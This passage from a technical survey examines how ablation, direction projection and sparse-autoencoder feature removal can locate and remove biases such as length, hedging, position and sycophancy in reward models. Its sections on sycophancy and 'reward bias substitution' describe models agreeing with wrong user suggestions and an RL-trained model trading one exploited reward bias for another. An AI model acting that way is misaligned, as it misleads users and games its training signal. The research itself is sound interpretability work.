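Removing a neuron may also have little effect because a later part of the network compensates. Suppose r = a + 0.8b, where a is normally 1 and a later neuron computes b = 1 − a. In a normal run, b is 0 and a supplies the whole reward. Setting a to 0 raises b to 1, so the reward falls only from 1 to 0.8. Unlike a redundant copy, b is inactive in the normal run, so a search among active neurons would miss it.

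McGrath and colleagues described this behaviour in language models in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated for part of the lost effect. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that such self-repair is usually incomplete and varies between prompts, and traced part of it to the final normalisation step. The earlier toy response shows how normalisation can do this. With h = (3, 4, 5) and w = (2, 1, 0), its normalised reward is 2.45. Removing axis 1 would lower the reward by 1.47 if the divisor stayed the same. But the removal also shortens the hidden state, which makes the divisor smaller, so the reward falls by only 1.37.

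Later layers can also recompute a concept from the text. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied this in Ouro-2.6B, a language model that passes the text through the same 48 layers four times. For questions the model had answered correctly, they removed the direction of the concept each question was about. When they removed it only in the second pass, all 42 answers stayed correct. When they also removed it in the later passes, 71% stayed correct. Removing the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer.

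They then removed ten directions in the second pass, chosen to account for as much of the hidden state as possible. This left 6 of the 42 answers correct, whereas removing ten directions for random words left 87% to 97% correct in the models they tested. The later passes could restore one missing direction but not ten. In a related experiment, Wang and Reid swapped the concept for a different one in the second pass and followed the cases in which the model's answer did not change. At the end of that pass, the new answer had a median rank of 7 among possible next tokens. By the end of the fourth pass, it had dropped to 44 and the original answer was back in first place.

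An ordinary reward model runs each layer only once, so it can't repair itself in quite this way. But its later layers can still use attention to recover the length or the hedge from the response. Removing the concept at every layer, as Jalal-Kamali did, prevents this but is a much more invasive edit.

Millière and Buckner discuss a definition of causation under which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all other variables stay fixed. Ordinary ablation does not keep them fixed, because every later neuron can react. In the toy example, removing a lowers the reward by only 0.2 when b can react, but by the full point when b is frozen at 0. The full point is a's direct contribution, which is the number needed to explain how the model computes its reward. Someone who wants to remove a bias by deleting neurons needs the 0.2 figure instead, because it includes the reactions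 of later neurons.

### Activations outside the normal range

Redundancy and repair make neurons look less important than they are, but an unnatural replacement value can make them look more important. Suppose a is 5 for long responses and 4 for short ones. Later layers add a to the reward, but subtract 10 points if a is below 1, which never happens with real text. Setting a to zero lowers the reward for a long response from 5 to −10, a change of 15 points, although long and short responses normally differ by only one point. Setting a to its average of 4.5 changes each reward by half a point, which is much closer to the neuron's real influence.

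However, the average isn't always the safer choice. Li and Janson found that zero ablation did more harm than mean ablation in GPT-2, but Morcos and colleagues found the reverse in image classifiers and therefore used zero. This is likely because the classifiers' units passed through a function that turns negative values into zero. Zero is then a common value that later layers handle well, while the average may lie between two common values and rarely occur.

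In *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how language models represent moral and other kinds of goodness, projecting out a direction had no reliable effect. The experimenters then doubled the strength to α = 2, which reverses the component along the direction (v·h) instead of removing it. Reversing the morality component did affect the model's moral ratings. But if v·h normally lies between 8 and 10, the edited values lie between −10 and −8, which later layers may never have encountered. The experiment therefore shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that the model needs it. The weak result at normal strength is better evidence about need, and it suggests that other directions carry enough of the same information.

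A simple check is to also run resample ablation. If the effect becomes much smaller, most of it probably came from the unusual value. The check is imperfect because a value that is normal for one neuron can still be very unusual in combination with the other neurons' values.

### General damage and double dissociation

Ablation can also make a neuron seem specialised when removing it has only made the whole network less reliable. Suppose a reward model prefers the shorter of two otherwise equal responses by 1 point, and the correct one by 5 points. If removing a neuron adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to both margins, the model will still choose the shorter response 69% of the time and the correct one more than 99% of the time. The neuron seems specific to length because the length preference had the smaller margin, even though removing the neuron added the same amount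 of noise to both.

Jonas and Kording made a similar point in 2017 by simulating an old microprocessor running three video games and disabling its transistors one at a time. They found some transistors whose removal stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations that the other games happened not to depend on, so it would be wrong to conclude that they represent a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

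Neuropsychologists guard against the first of these errors by looking for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing part B harms task 2 but not task 1. If task 1 were just more fragile, both removals would harm it. In a reward model, removing the length neurons should shrink only the length margin, and removing the correctness neurons should shrink only the correctness margin. This test requires candidate neurons for at least two concepts. Even a double dissociation doesn't reveal what a part computes, as the microprocessor example shows.

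Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report what looks like a double dissociation. They trained 54 small reward models on preferences for helpful answers, harmless answers or both. In each model, they ranked neurons by average activation on data for its training objective and set the top 10% to zero. In the harmless-only models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tests. In the helpful-only models, it lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised harmlessness accuracy by about 5. They conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and suppresses the other.

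The individual tests allow a simpler explanation. Three of them, in per cent, are:

| Test | Harmless-only, before → after | Helpful-only, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse (XSTest) | 98.7 → 71.2 | 11.5 → 27.5 |
| Should respond (XSTest) | 5.8 → 32.8 | 91.4 → 70.1 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0 → 71.6 | 18.7 → 35.1 |

Ablation moved accuracy closer to 50% on all eight harmlessness tests for both kinds of model, lowering high accuracies and raising low ones. This would happen if ablation just made the models' scores noisier. A model that almost always prefers refusals does badly on tests where it should answer, so any damage that makes its choices more random improves its accuracy there. The ablated models' scores also clustered around zero, which fits a weaker signal. Tanwar and Atanasova found that removing randomly chosen neurons had less effect, but setting neurons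 with high average activation to zero also removes more from the computation.

Average activation is also an uncertain guide to importance. In a deep layer of Oskin's model, the strongest pattern of activity accounted for most of the variance, but restoring it alone recovered only 3.7% of the effect of ablation.

The models trained on both objectives provide a better test because researchers can remove both sets of neurons from the same network. Tanwar and Atanasova separated the neurons that ranked highly for both objectives from those that ranked highly for only one.

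| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmless only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpful only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

There is little sign of a double dissociation here. Removing the harmless-only neurons slightly reduced performance on both kinds of test, and removing the helpful-only neurons had almost no effect. Removing the shared neurons did far more damage, partly because there are more of them. They make up about half of the two sets combined, so they are roughly twice as numerous as either exclusive kind. The result favours entanglement between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it could also mean that the shared neurons are needed for scoring any response. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found similarly general units in an image classifier, alongside units that mattered only for particular classes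 and units that did not matter at all. Testing a third, unrelated concept, such as arithmetic or grammar, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) includes two tests that remove a concept from a network. The modularity test requires that probes can no longer read the removed concept but can still read the others. The causality test requires that predictions that depend on the removed concept fall to chance accuracy and that all other predictions stay the same. Lovering and Pavlick applied both tests to image networks, using artificial pictures whose classes combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline. The networks passed the modularity test but failed the causality test. A study of a reward model that checked only whether probes could still read the other concepts might therefore miss a causality failure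 in the reward itself.

### Joint ablation and Shapley values

To deal with redundancy, experimenters can remove neurons together, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A hidden state with 4,096 entries has 8.4 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. They therefore have to choose groups in advance, for example by their cosine similarity with a probe, and the result depends on how well they choose. Removing larger groups also does more general damage, so they need to compare each group with random groups of the same size and similar activation.

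Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the total effect among the neurons. One removes all the neurons in some order, notes how much the reward falls when neuron i goes, and averages this over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ (reward just before removing i − reward just after)

where the sum runs over the n! orders. For two copies, the first removal costs nothing and the second costs the whole point, so each neuron gets half a point on average. The next table compares this with three other toy models, all of which give a reward of 1 before ablation and 0 after both neurons are gone.

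| How a and b produce the reward | Effect of removing only a | Effect of removing only b | Shapley values of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each adds half a point: (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both necessary: min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| b replaces 80% of a when a is missing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Shapley values always add up to the full effect, so they don't overlook redundant neurons. But they are identical in the first three models, which respond very differently to deleting a neuron. They also give b a large share in the last model, although b does nothing in a normal run. Single and joint effects are therefore worth reporting too. There is redundancy or repair if the single effects add up to much less than the joint effect, and the neurons depend on one another if the sum is much more.

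Yang and colleagues' results for Llama show why testing a single order isn't enough. They divided the toxicity-reducing neurons into four groups that contributed about equally to the shift along the toxic direction. When they set the groups to their post-DPO activations one after another, toxicity fell by a further 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. Judged by these steps, the first group hardly matters and the last accounts for more than half of the reduction, but a different order might give quite different numbers. Computing exact Shapley values for four groups would require only 16 combinations.

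With single neurons, one has to sample the orders of ablation at random. For 100 neurons and 200 orders, this takes about 20,000 runs of the reward model for each response. On average, half of the neurons are ablated in these runs, so the hidden states may be even less natural than after a single ablation. Grouping neurons makes the calculation feasible, but one can then no longer tell whether a concept depends on one neuron in a group or on all of them.

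## Which reward-model biases can be removed with one direction?

Ablating a direction avoids having to choose which neurons to group, because one direction can combine small contributions from all of them. Fein and colleagues projected difference-of-means directions for several biases out of the final hidden state of five reward models. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and have different base models (Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B). The other two are AllenAI-Llama-8B and an older, much weaker OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

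They call length, hedging and answer position low-complexity biases, which a linear projection can largely correct. Agreement with the user and a preference for particular language models' style are harder to correct this way, and they call these high-complexity biases. This distinction resembles the one between localised and distributed concepts, but the two may not match. This kind of projection removes the average reward gap even for a distributed concept, so the results for individual choices, new kinds of text and the model's other abilities are more informative.

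### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues added an incorrect answer to each pair of concise and verbose maths solutions. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. A model without length bias would do equally well with the concise and verbose versions.

| Reward model | Accuracy with concise answers, before → after | Accuracy with verbose answers, before → after |
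|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa preferred long answers so strongly that it seemed good at maths when the correct answer was the longer one. Without the length direction, it did no better than chance. The four newer models instead prefer short answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated against verbosity. Projection closed about three quarters of the gap between concise and verbose answers in three of these models. In the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, it closed only about a quarter, and the change was not statistically significant.

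The remaining gaps are evidence against a purely one-directional length bias. After projection, verbose and concise answers should receive nearly the same reward on average. If verbosity still raises some scores and lowers others, the added scatter reduces the accuracy of a model that is usually right. Accuracy with concise answers barely changed in the newer models, so the length direction seems to share little with correctness, at least in maths.

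The direction also affects other kinds of text. On RewardBench2, the rank correlation between DeBERTa's reward and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the newer models, the correlation started between 0.267 and 0.465 and rose slightly after projection, with the largest rise in AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the projection undid some of the penalty on long answers. That fits the maths results, but longer responses may be better on this benchmark, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the models became less biased.

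### Hedging and stated confidence

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. After projection, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The algebra predicts a penalty near zero, so the more interesting question is which hedged answers the models then preferred.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Qwen-8B originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 99.8% of the questions where it had ranked that answer first and 98.7% of those where it had not. After projection, the figures were 69.6% and 49.7%. On all four question-answering benchmarks, all five models then preferred the direct version more often for questions they got right than for those they got wrong. Fein and colleagues conclude that projection lets the models' real uncertainty affect their preference for hedging.

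Part of the difference could be a selection effect. A reward model gets a question right when the direct correct answer scores high. If that score is high partly by chance, the direct answer will also tend to beat the hedged one, even if the model does not represent its own uncertainty. Projection also made one model worse by Fein and colleagues' own standard, which is that a direct correct answer should always score at least as high as a hedged one. On the questions it got right, Skywork-Qwen-8B almost always met this standard before projection but failed it about 30% of the time afterwards.

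For stated confidence, the measure is again the rank correlation between the confidence statement a model scores highest and whether the model picked the right answer. Higher values mean better calibration. The table repeats the earlier figures for Skywork-Qwen-8B and adds those for the other four models.

| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
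| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two thirds in Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues suggest that the better-calibrated models also use these directions for warranted confidence, so projection removes useful information along with the bias. Half-strength projection avoids most of the damage, but Skywork-Llama-8B's gain of 0.003 is well within the margin of error of 0.009. The best strength also differs between models, so finding it requires questions with known answers.

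This intervention removes more than one direction, because there is one for each confidence level. The average hidden states of three groups differ in at most two dimensions, so it takes up to two directions to capture the differences between "low", "medium" and "high". For four answer positions, it takes up to three.

### Answer position

To measure position bias, Fein and colleagues placed the correct answer at each of the four options, A to D, and recorded the accuracy at each position. In DeBERTa, the standard deviation of these four accuracies on maths questions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points after projection.

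The newer models improved much less. Only five of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks showed a significant reduction, and none exceeded 27%. Skywork-Llama-8B hardly changed on any benchmark. When the options were listed in a sentence instead, its accuracy on maths questions differed between the first and last positions by 24.3 points before projection and 19.1 points after. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, projection increased the corresponding gap on MMLU from 3.3 to 5.5 points. These results give little support for calling position bias tractable in these models.

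One possible reason is that the directions come only from correct answers in different positions. Projecting them out makes the average reward for correct answers the same in every position, but the rewards for competing wrong answers may still depend on their position.

### Effects on ranking and selection

Projecting out the directions for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. A non-inferiority test, which checks whether a loss is smaller than a chosen margin, showed that the loss was below five percentage points. Fein and colleagues chose this margin because it is roughly the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. A reward model could therefore drop from first place to fifth and still pass. None of the tested interventions lowered accuracy by more than 1.9 points in any of the four newer models.

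They also tested the length projection in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With N = 64 and prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the projection reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge that corrects for length preferred the responses selected with the projection to those selected without it for four of the five reward models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the responses selected with the projection won 46.2% of the time.

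For this test they replaced the maths-based length direction with one computed from the longest and shortest AlpacaEval responses, because the choice of texts matters in open-ended tasks. A direction that captured length in general would not have needed replacing, so this is further evidence that length has somewhat different directions in different kinds of text.

On maths problems, removing length bias by projection raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the average for the other four models stayed at 69.4%.

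Whether a method appears to remove length bias can depend on how the bias is measured. A rival method by Huang and colleagues adjusts rewards using the overall relationship between reward and length. It cut the average correlation between the two across all AlpacaEval responses from 0.316 to 0.037, but within individual prompts the average size of the correlation was 0.116, slightly above the original 0.10. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

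Removing one bias can also make a language model exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, with and without a penalty on response length. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The experiment used a fixed penalty per token rather than a projection, and the penalty may have been larger than the length bias it was meant to cancel. But since shorter answers leave less room for hedging, projecting out a length direction might have a similar side effect.

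Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another bias. The same edited reward model can have either effect, depending on the language model trained against it. RewardBench2 accuracy is such a score, so the small losses reported above can't show that the edited model is safe to train against.

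### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They first used only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it 23.7% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63.3% (DeBERTa) of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so 58.3% of the time, so newer models can have this problem too. When the suggestion was right, the four newer models agreed with it 84.0% to 99.6% of the time.

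They then computed a direction from responses that agreed or disagreed with the suggestion and projected that direction out. The next table shows how often wrong suggestions misled the models on questions they could answer, and how often right suggestions helped them on questions they couldn't. The figures are simple averages over the four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Misled by a wrong suggestion, before → after | Helped by a right suggestion, before → after |
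|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

In every model, useful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is collinear with useful signals and therefore complex. But if agreement had a single direction of its own, removing that direction would also remove useful agreement.

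Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to an answer for agreeing with the user and 1 point to the answer it judges correct. When the two answers differ, the user's answer wins by 2 to 1. This misleads the model when its own judgement is right and the user is wrong, and helps it when the reverse is true. Removing the 2 points corrects the first case but spoils the second. The model can't keep only the helpful agreement, because its own judgement is wrong in those cases, so a successful removal should also remove this kind of agreement. A better test for entanglement would use correct suggestions on questions the model can already answer, where a model that ignored the user would still agree.

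After projection, wrong suggestions still misled the models 18% to 64% of the time. A model that ignored suggestions would be misled or helped almost 0% of the time, because wrong suggestions are tested only on questions it got right without them, and correct suggestions only on questions it got wrong. Either the suggestion still affects the reward through other directions, or the projection damaged the models' ability to rank answers. Testing the projected models on the same questions without suggestions would show which explanation is right.

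Experiments on a chat model also suggest that a general agreement direction is the wrong target. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed a direction from cases where Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed or disagreed with a user, then added it to the hidden state to encourage disagreement. This reduced agreement by 89% on matters of taste, where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, and by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. The hidden states for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions, but the agreement direction overlapped equally with both. The model may therefore separate them in a way that a single average over all agreement can't capture.

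A single direction can still be useful for reducing sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy inside a reward model and penalised the reward when the probe detected it. Optimising against the adjusted reward made several open language models less sycophantic. If such a probe reads the final hidden state h along a unit vector p, a penalty of λ(p·h) changes the reward head from w to w − λp. Projecting p out of w is the special case λ = w·p. With a larger λ, agreement lowers the reward, which may reduce sycophancy further but also increases the risk of discouraging useful agreement.

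### Counting directions by repeated removal

If one projection leaves part of a concept behind, the natural next step is to look for the rest and remove that too. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to detect the concept in the hidden states.
2. Project out the probe's direction, so that this probe no longer works.
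3. Train a new probe on the projected hidden states.
4. Repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

With two classes, each round removes one direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, but the number of rounds is not necessarily the number of directions that the concept occupies. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. A small non-linear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy.

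*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that the number of projection rounds needed to remove a concept depends on the method. Projecting out one difference-of-means direction stopped linear classifiers from detecting the concept about as well as the 10 to 15 rounds that INLP needed on the same task. INLP trains a classifier to find the direction that best separates the classes, which can differ from the direction in which the concept shifts the hidden state.

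For example, suppose a concept always shifts the hidden state by (2, 2), and hidden states otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 along axis 1 and 2 along axis 2. The best linear classifier divides each component of the shift by the variance along that axis, so it points along (2, 0.5). Projecting this direction out leaves about half of the shift, so INLP needs a second round and counts two directions for a concept that has only one. Projecting out the shift itself removes the concept in one round.

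A distributed concept can also look localised, because one difference-of-means projection can make the averages equal while the concept still changes the reward in individual pairs. The number of directions removed therefore doesn't prove whether a concept is localised or distributed.

Fein and colleagues used INLP to support their two categories, but they report results only for removing one direction, so they don't count the rounds. The table gives the range of their probes' AUC (0.5 is chance) across the five reward models.

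| What the probe separates | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Answer positions (best case) | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Verbose and concise answers | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Model styles | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

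Hedging best fits the idea of a single direction, since removing one direction brings the probe's AUC close to chance in every model. Length fits less well, because its probe still reaches an AUC of 0.770 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B after one direction is removed. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that this smaller model encodes length in several directions.

In Skywork-Qwen-8B, one removal lowered the probe's AUC for position from 0.935 to 0.524, but projecting out the position directions reduced the position bias on maths questions only from 7.8 to 6.4 points. Although the two experiments removed somewhat different directions, they show that a concept can still influence the reward after it becomes hard for a probe to read.

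The hedging and length rows compare responses with and without the concept, but the sycophancy row compares agreement with wrong suggestions to agreement with right ones. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the final hidden state doesn't linearly distinguish these two kinds of agreement. It doesn't show how many directions are needed to distinguish agreement from disagreement. Fein and colleagues take the values below 0.5 as a possible sign of redundant encoding, but those values could also be noise around chance.

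### Is a preference for style complex?

Fein and colleagues also measured whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. They compared each response's probability under one language model with its median probability under nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger, such as the 0.37 correlation between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's reward and how typical the text was of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

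They classify style bias as high-complexity and write that a linear probe can't correct it, because style depends on the prompt and is mixed with content. However, they don't report projecting out a style direction and measuring the reward. Their only linear removal test, INLP, suggests that style is easier to remove than length. After one removal, the average AUC was 0.55 for style, closer to chance than the 0.63 for length. The comparison isn't quite fair because style was harder to detect in the first place, but the result doesn't support treating style as more complex than length.

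### Distributed, or shared with correctness?

Projecting out a single direction can fail because the concept is distributed, or because it is localised in a direction that also carries correctness. Fein and colleagues' high-complexity category includes both cases, since they describe its biases as hard to decompose linearly but also as collinear with useful signals. A bias that lies exactly along a useful signal is geometrically simple but hard to remove safely.

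Repeated removal could tell the two apart if each round measured the reward as well as the probe:

| After each round | Distributed concept | Localised concept that shares its direction with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the concept on the reward | Shrinks gradually | Disappears in the first round |
| Preference for correct answers | Stays about the same | Falls in the first round, then stays about the same |
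| Probe for the concept | Works for several rounds | Fails after the first round |

A test at the last layer would again have to measure the effect on the reward by averaging the absolute change in each pair. The pairs should cover several kinds of text, such as prose, code and lists.

The existing results fit different columns. Length in the newer models looks slightly distributed, since part of the gap remains while accuracy with concise answers hardly falls. Stated confidence in the two Llama-based models looks more like the shared case, because removing it damages calibration, even though it and length both count as low-complexity. Agreement with the user fits neither column well after one round, because much of the harmful effect remains and useful agreement also falls.

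Damage to correctness is also not proof that the reward model itself mixes the two concepts. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that if a concept is correlated with the main task, a probe for the concept may partly pick up the task instead. Suppose a reward head is w = (1, 0), so it rewards correctness on axis 1 and ignores length on axis 2. If longer answers were more often correct in the probe's training data, the probe might point along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting that out changes the head to

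w′ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The reward for correctness drops by about a third, and the head now penalises length, which previously did not affect its reward. To avoid this, the examples should include as many correct long answers as correct short ones.

### Editing only what the head reads

Projection at the final hidden state does not change any earlier computation. If a middle layer computes a lower correctness value for an answer because it is long, the head receives that lower value, and removing the length direction at the final hidden state may not correct it. Fein and colleagues' failures to remove the agreement bias therefore show only that projection at the last layer was not enough.

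Intermediate layers may be a better place to separate harmful from useful agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed separate directions for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones in several chat models. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, but the directions partly realigned from layer 30 onwards. When Vennemeyer and colleagues projected out the directions for one kind of agreement in the later layers, a linear score could still detect the other kind.

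If reward models share this pattern, the two kinds of agreement have already partly merged again by the time an edit is applied just before the head. A fairer test of whether sycophancy can be removed on its own would be to project out only the direction for agreement with false claims, in a middle layer. Later layers could restore what the projection removed, so the test would have to measure the final reward, not just whether a probe fails at the edited layer.

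## Do sparse features separate concepts that single directions mix?

Projecting out a direction removes everything a hidden state has along it, including what other concepts contribute. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might avoid this. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, so an experimenter can delete only one feature's contribution, even if other features point partly the same way.

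### How feature ablation works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the active features up again:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + b₀

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is its activation, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. E, c, b₀ and the directions are all learned. Training minimises

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

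The first term penalises inaccurate copies of the hidden state, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations. Training uses no concept labels, so researchers or a language model name features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most.

In the earlier toy model, length points along (1, 0), correctness points along (0.6, 0.8), and w = (1, 0.5). A long, correct answer has the hidden state (1.6, 0.8) and a reward of 2. Projecting out the length direction reduces that reward to 0.4. An SAE whose dictionary contains both directions would describe the same answer as one unit of each. Setting the length feature to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which keeps the full reward of 1 for correctness. A short, correct answer also loses 0.6 points under projection, but it loses nothing under feature ablation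 because its length feature is already zero.

Sparse features separate concepts only if the encoder splits the hidden state correctly. With two features in two dimensions, only one split is possible. But the largest dictionaries in Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, have 131,072 features for hidden states with 4,096 entries, so countless combinations of features add up to the same hidden state. The SAE produces a sparse combination, which is correct only if the model's own concepts are sparse in the same way.

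The copy is also never exact. If e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, then zeroing feature k and passing on the decoder's output gives

h′ = h − e − z_k d_k

This removes the error term as well as the feature. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing the hidden states of a single layer of Skywork-Reward with their reconstructions, without removing any feature, changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average in layers 0 to 9, and much more erratically in later layers. Nadaf's average margins for the same model were 4.5 to 9.4 points, so the error is not negligible, although some of it should cancel between two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting only z_k d_k from the original hidden state avoids the problem. Otherwise, the experiment needs a control run with reconstruction alone.

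### An early case: "Thank you. No problem!"

In 2024, researchers trained SAEs, with about 32,000 features per layer, on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model). They used a fast linear approximation to shortlist 300 features that might affect the reward, then ablated them one at a time.

Removing some features changed the reward only for responses in which they were active. One feature was active on "know" after "I don't", and removing it raised the reward of a response containing "I don't know" from 4.79 to 6.02. The reward of the other response in the pair, where the feature was inactive, did not change.

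In their most instructive case, the researchers found that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably without improving the answer. They traced this to four features: one for "Thank you", one for "No problem" after a thank-you, one for the word "problem" in that phrase, and one for the punctuation. When they ablated all four together, the reward for "The capital of France is Paris" returned to its level without the pleasantries. The reward for "France's capital is Paris" fell a lot but stayed above that level.

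So four features accounted for the whole bonus for one wording but only part of it for another. The model's penalty for web addresses was harder to remove, and some of it remained after the five most important features for parts of an address were ablated. The researchers looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences and at short prompts, so these cases are better treated as examples than as estimates of how many features a typical concept needs.

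### Ten features for Markdown

SteerRM is a more systematic test. Sun and colleagues tried to remove a reward model's preference for Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists, without retraining the model. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then strip out the markup while keeping the wording. Filtering left 500 pairs, divided equally between chat, reasoning, maths and code.

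They passed both versions through each reward model, encoded the hidden states with Llama Scope's SAEs, and averaged every feature's activation over the tokens of a response. For feature j, μⱼ is the mean difference between the Markdown and plain versions, and σⱼ² is the variance of that difference across pairs. After rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1, they computed

scoreⱼ = μⱼ / (σⱼ² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They call this a strength-stability score. It rewards features that respond to Markdown strongly and consistently, but consistency can easily outweigh strength. Ignoring ε, a feature with a strength of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4 scores 2, while one with a strength of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 10.

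They selected the ten highest-scoring features from about 1.3 million in layers 0 to 9, set them to zero, and passed the reconstructed hidden states to the next layer. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles, to test six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. The correct answer has the fancier formatting on the Easy split, the incorrect answer has it on Hard, and both have the same formatting on Normal.

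| Reward model | Easy, before → after | Normal, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9% → 83.9% | 74.9% → 74.1% | 47.3% → 56.5% |
| QRM | 87.8% → 81.1% | 73.4% → 71.2% | 47.5% → 54.9% |
| URM | 83.9% → 78.3% | 73.7% → 73.0% | 53.7% → 61.0% |
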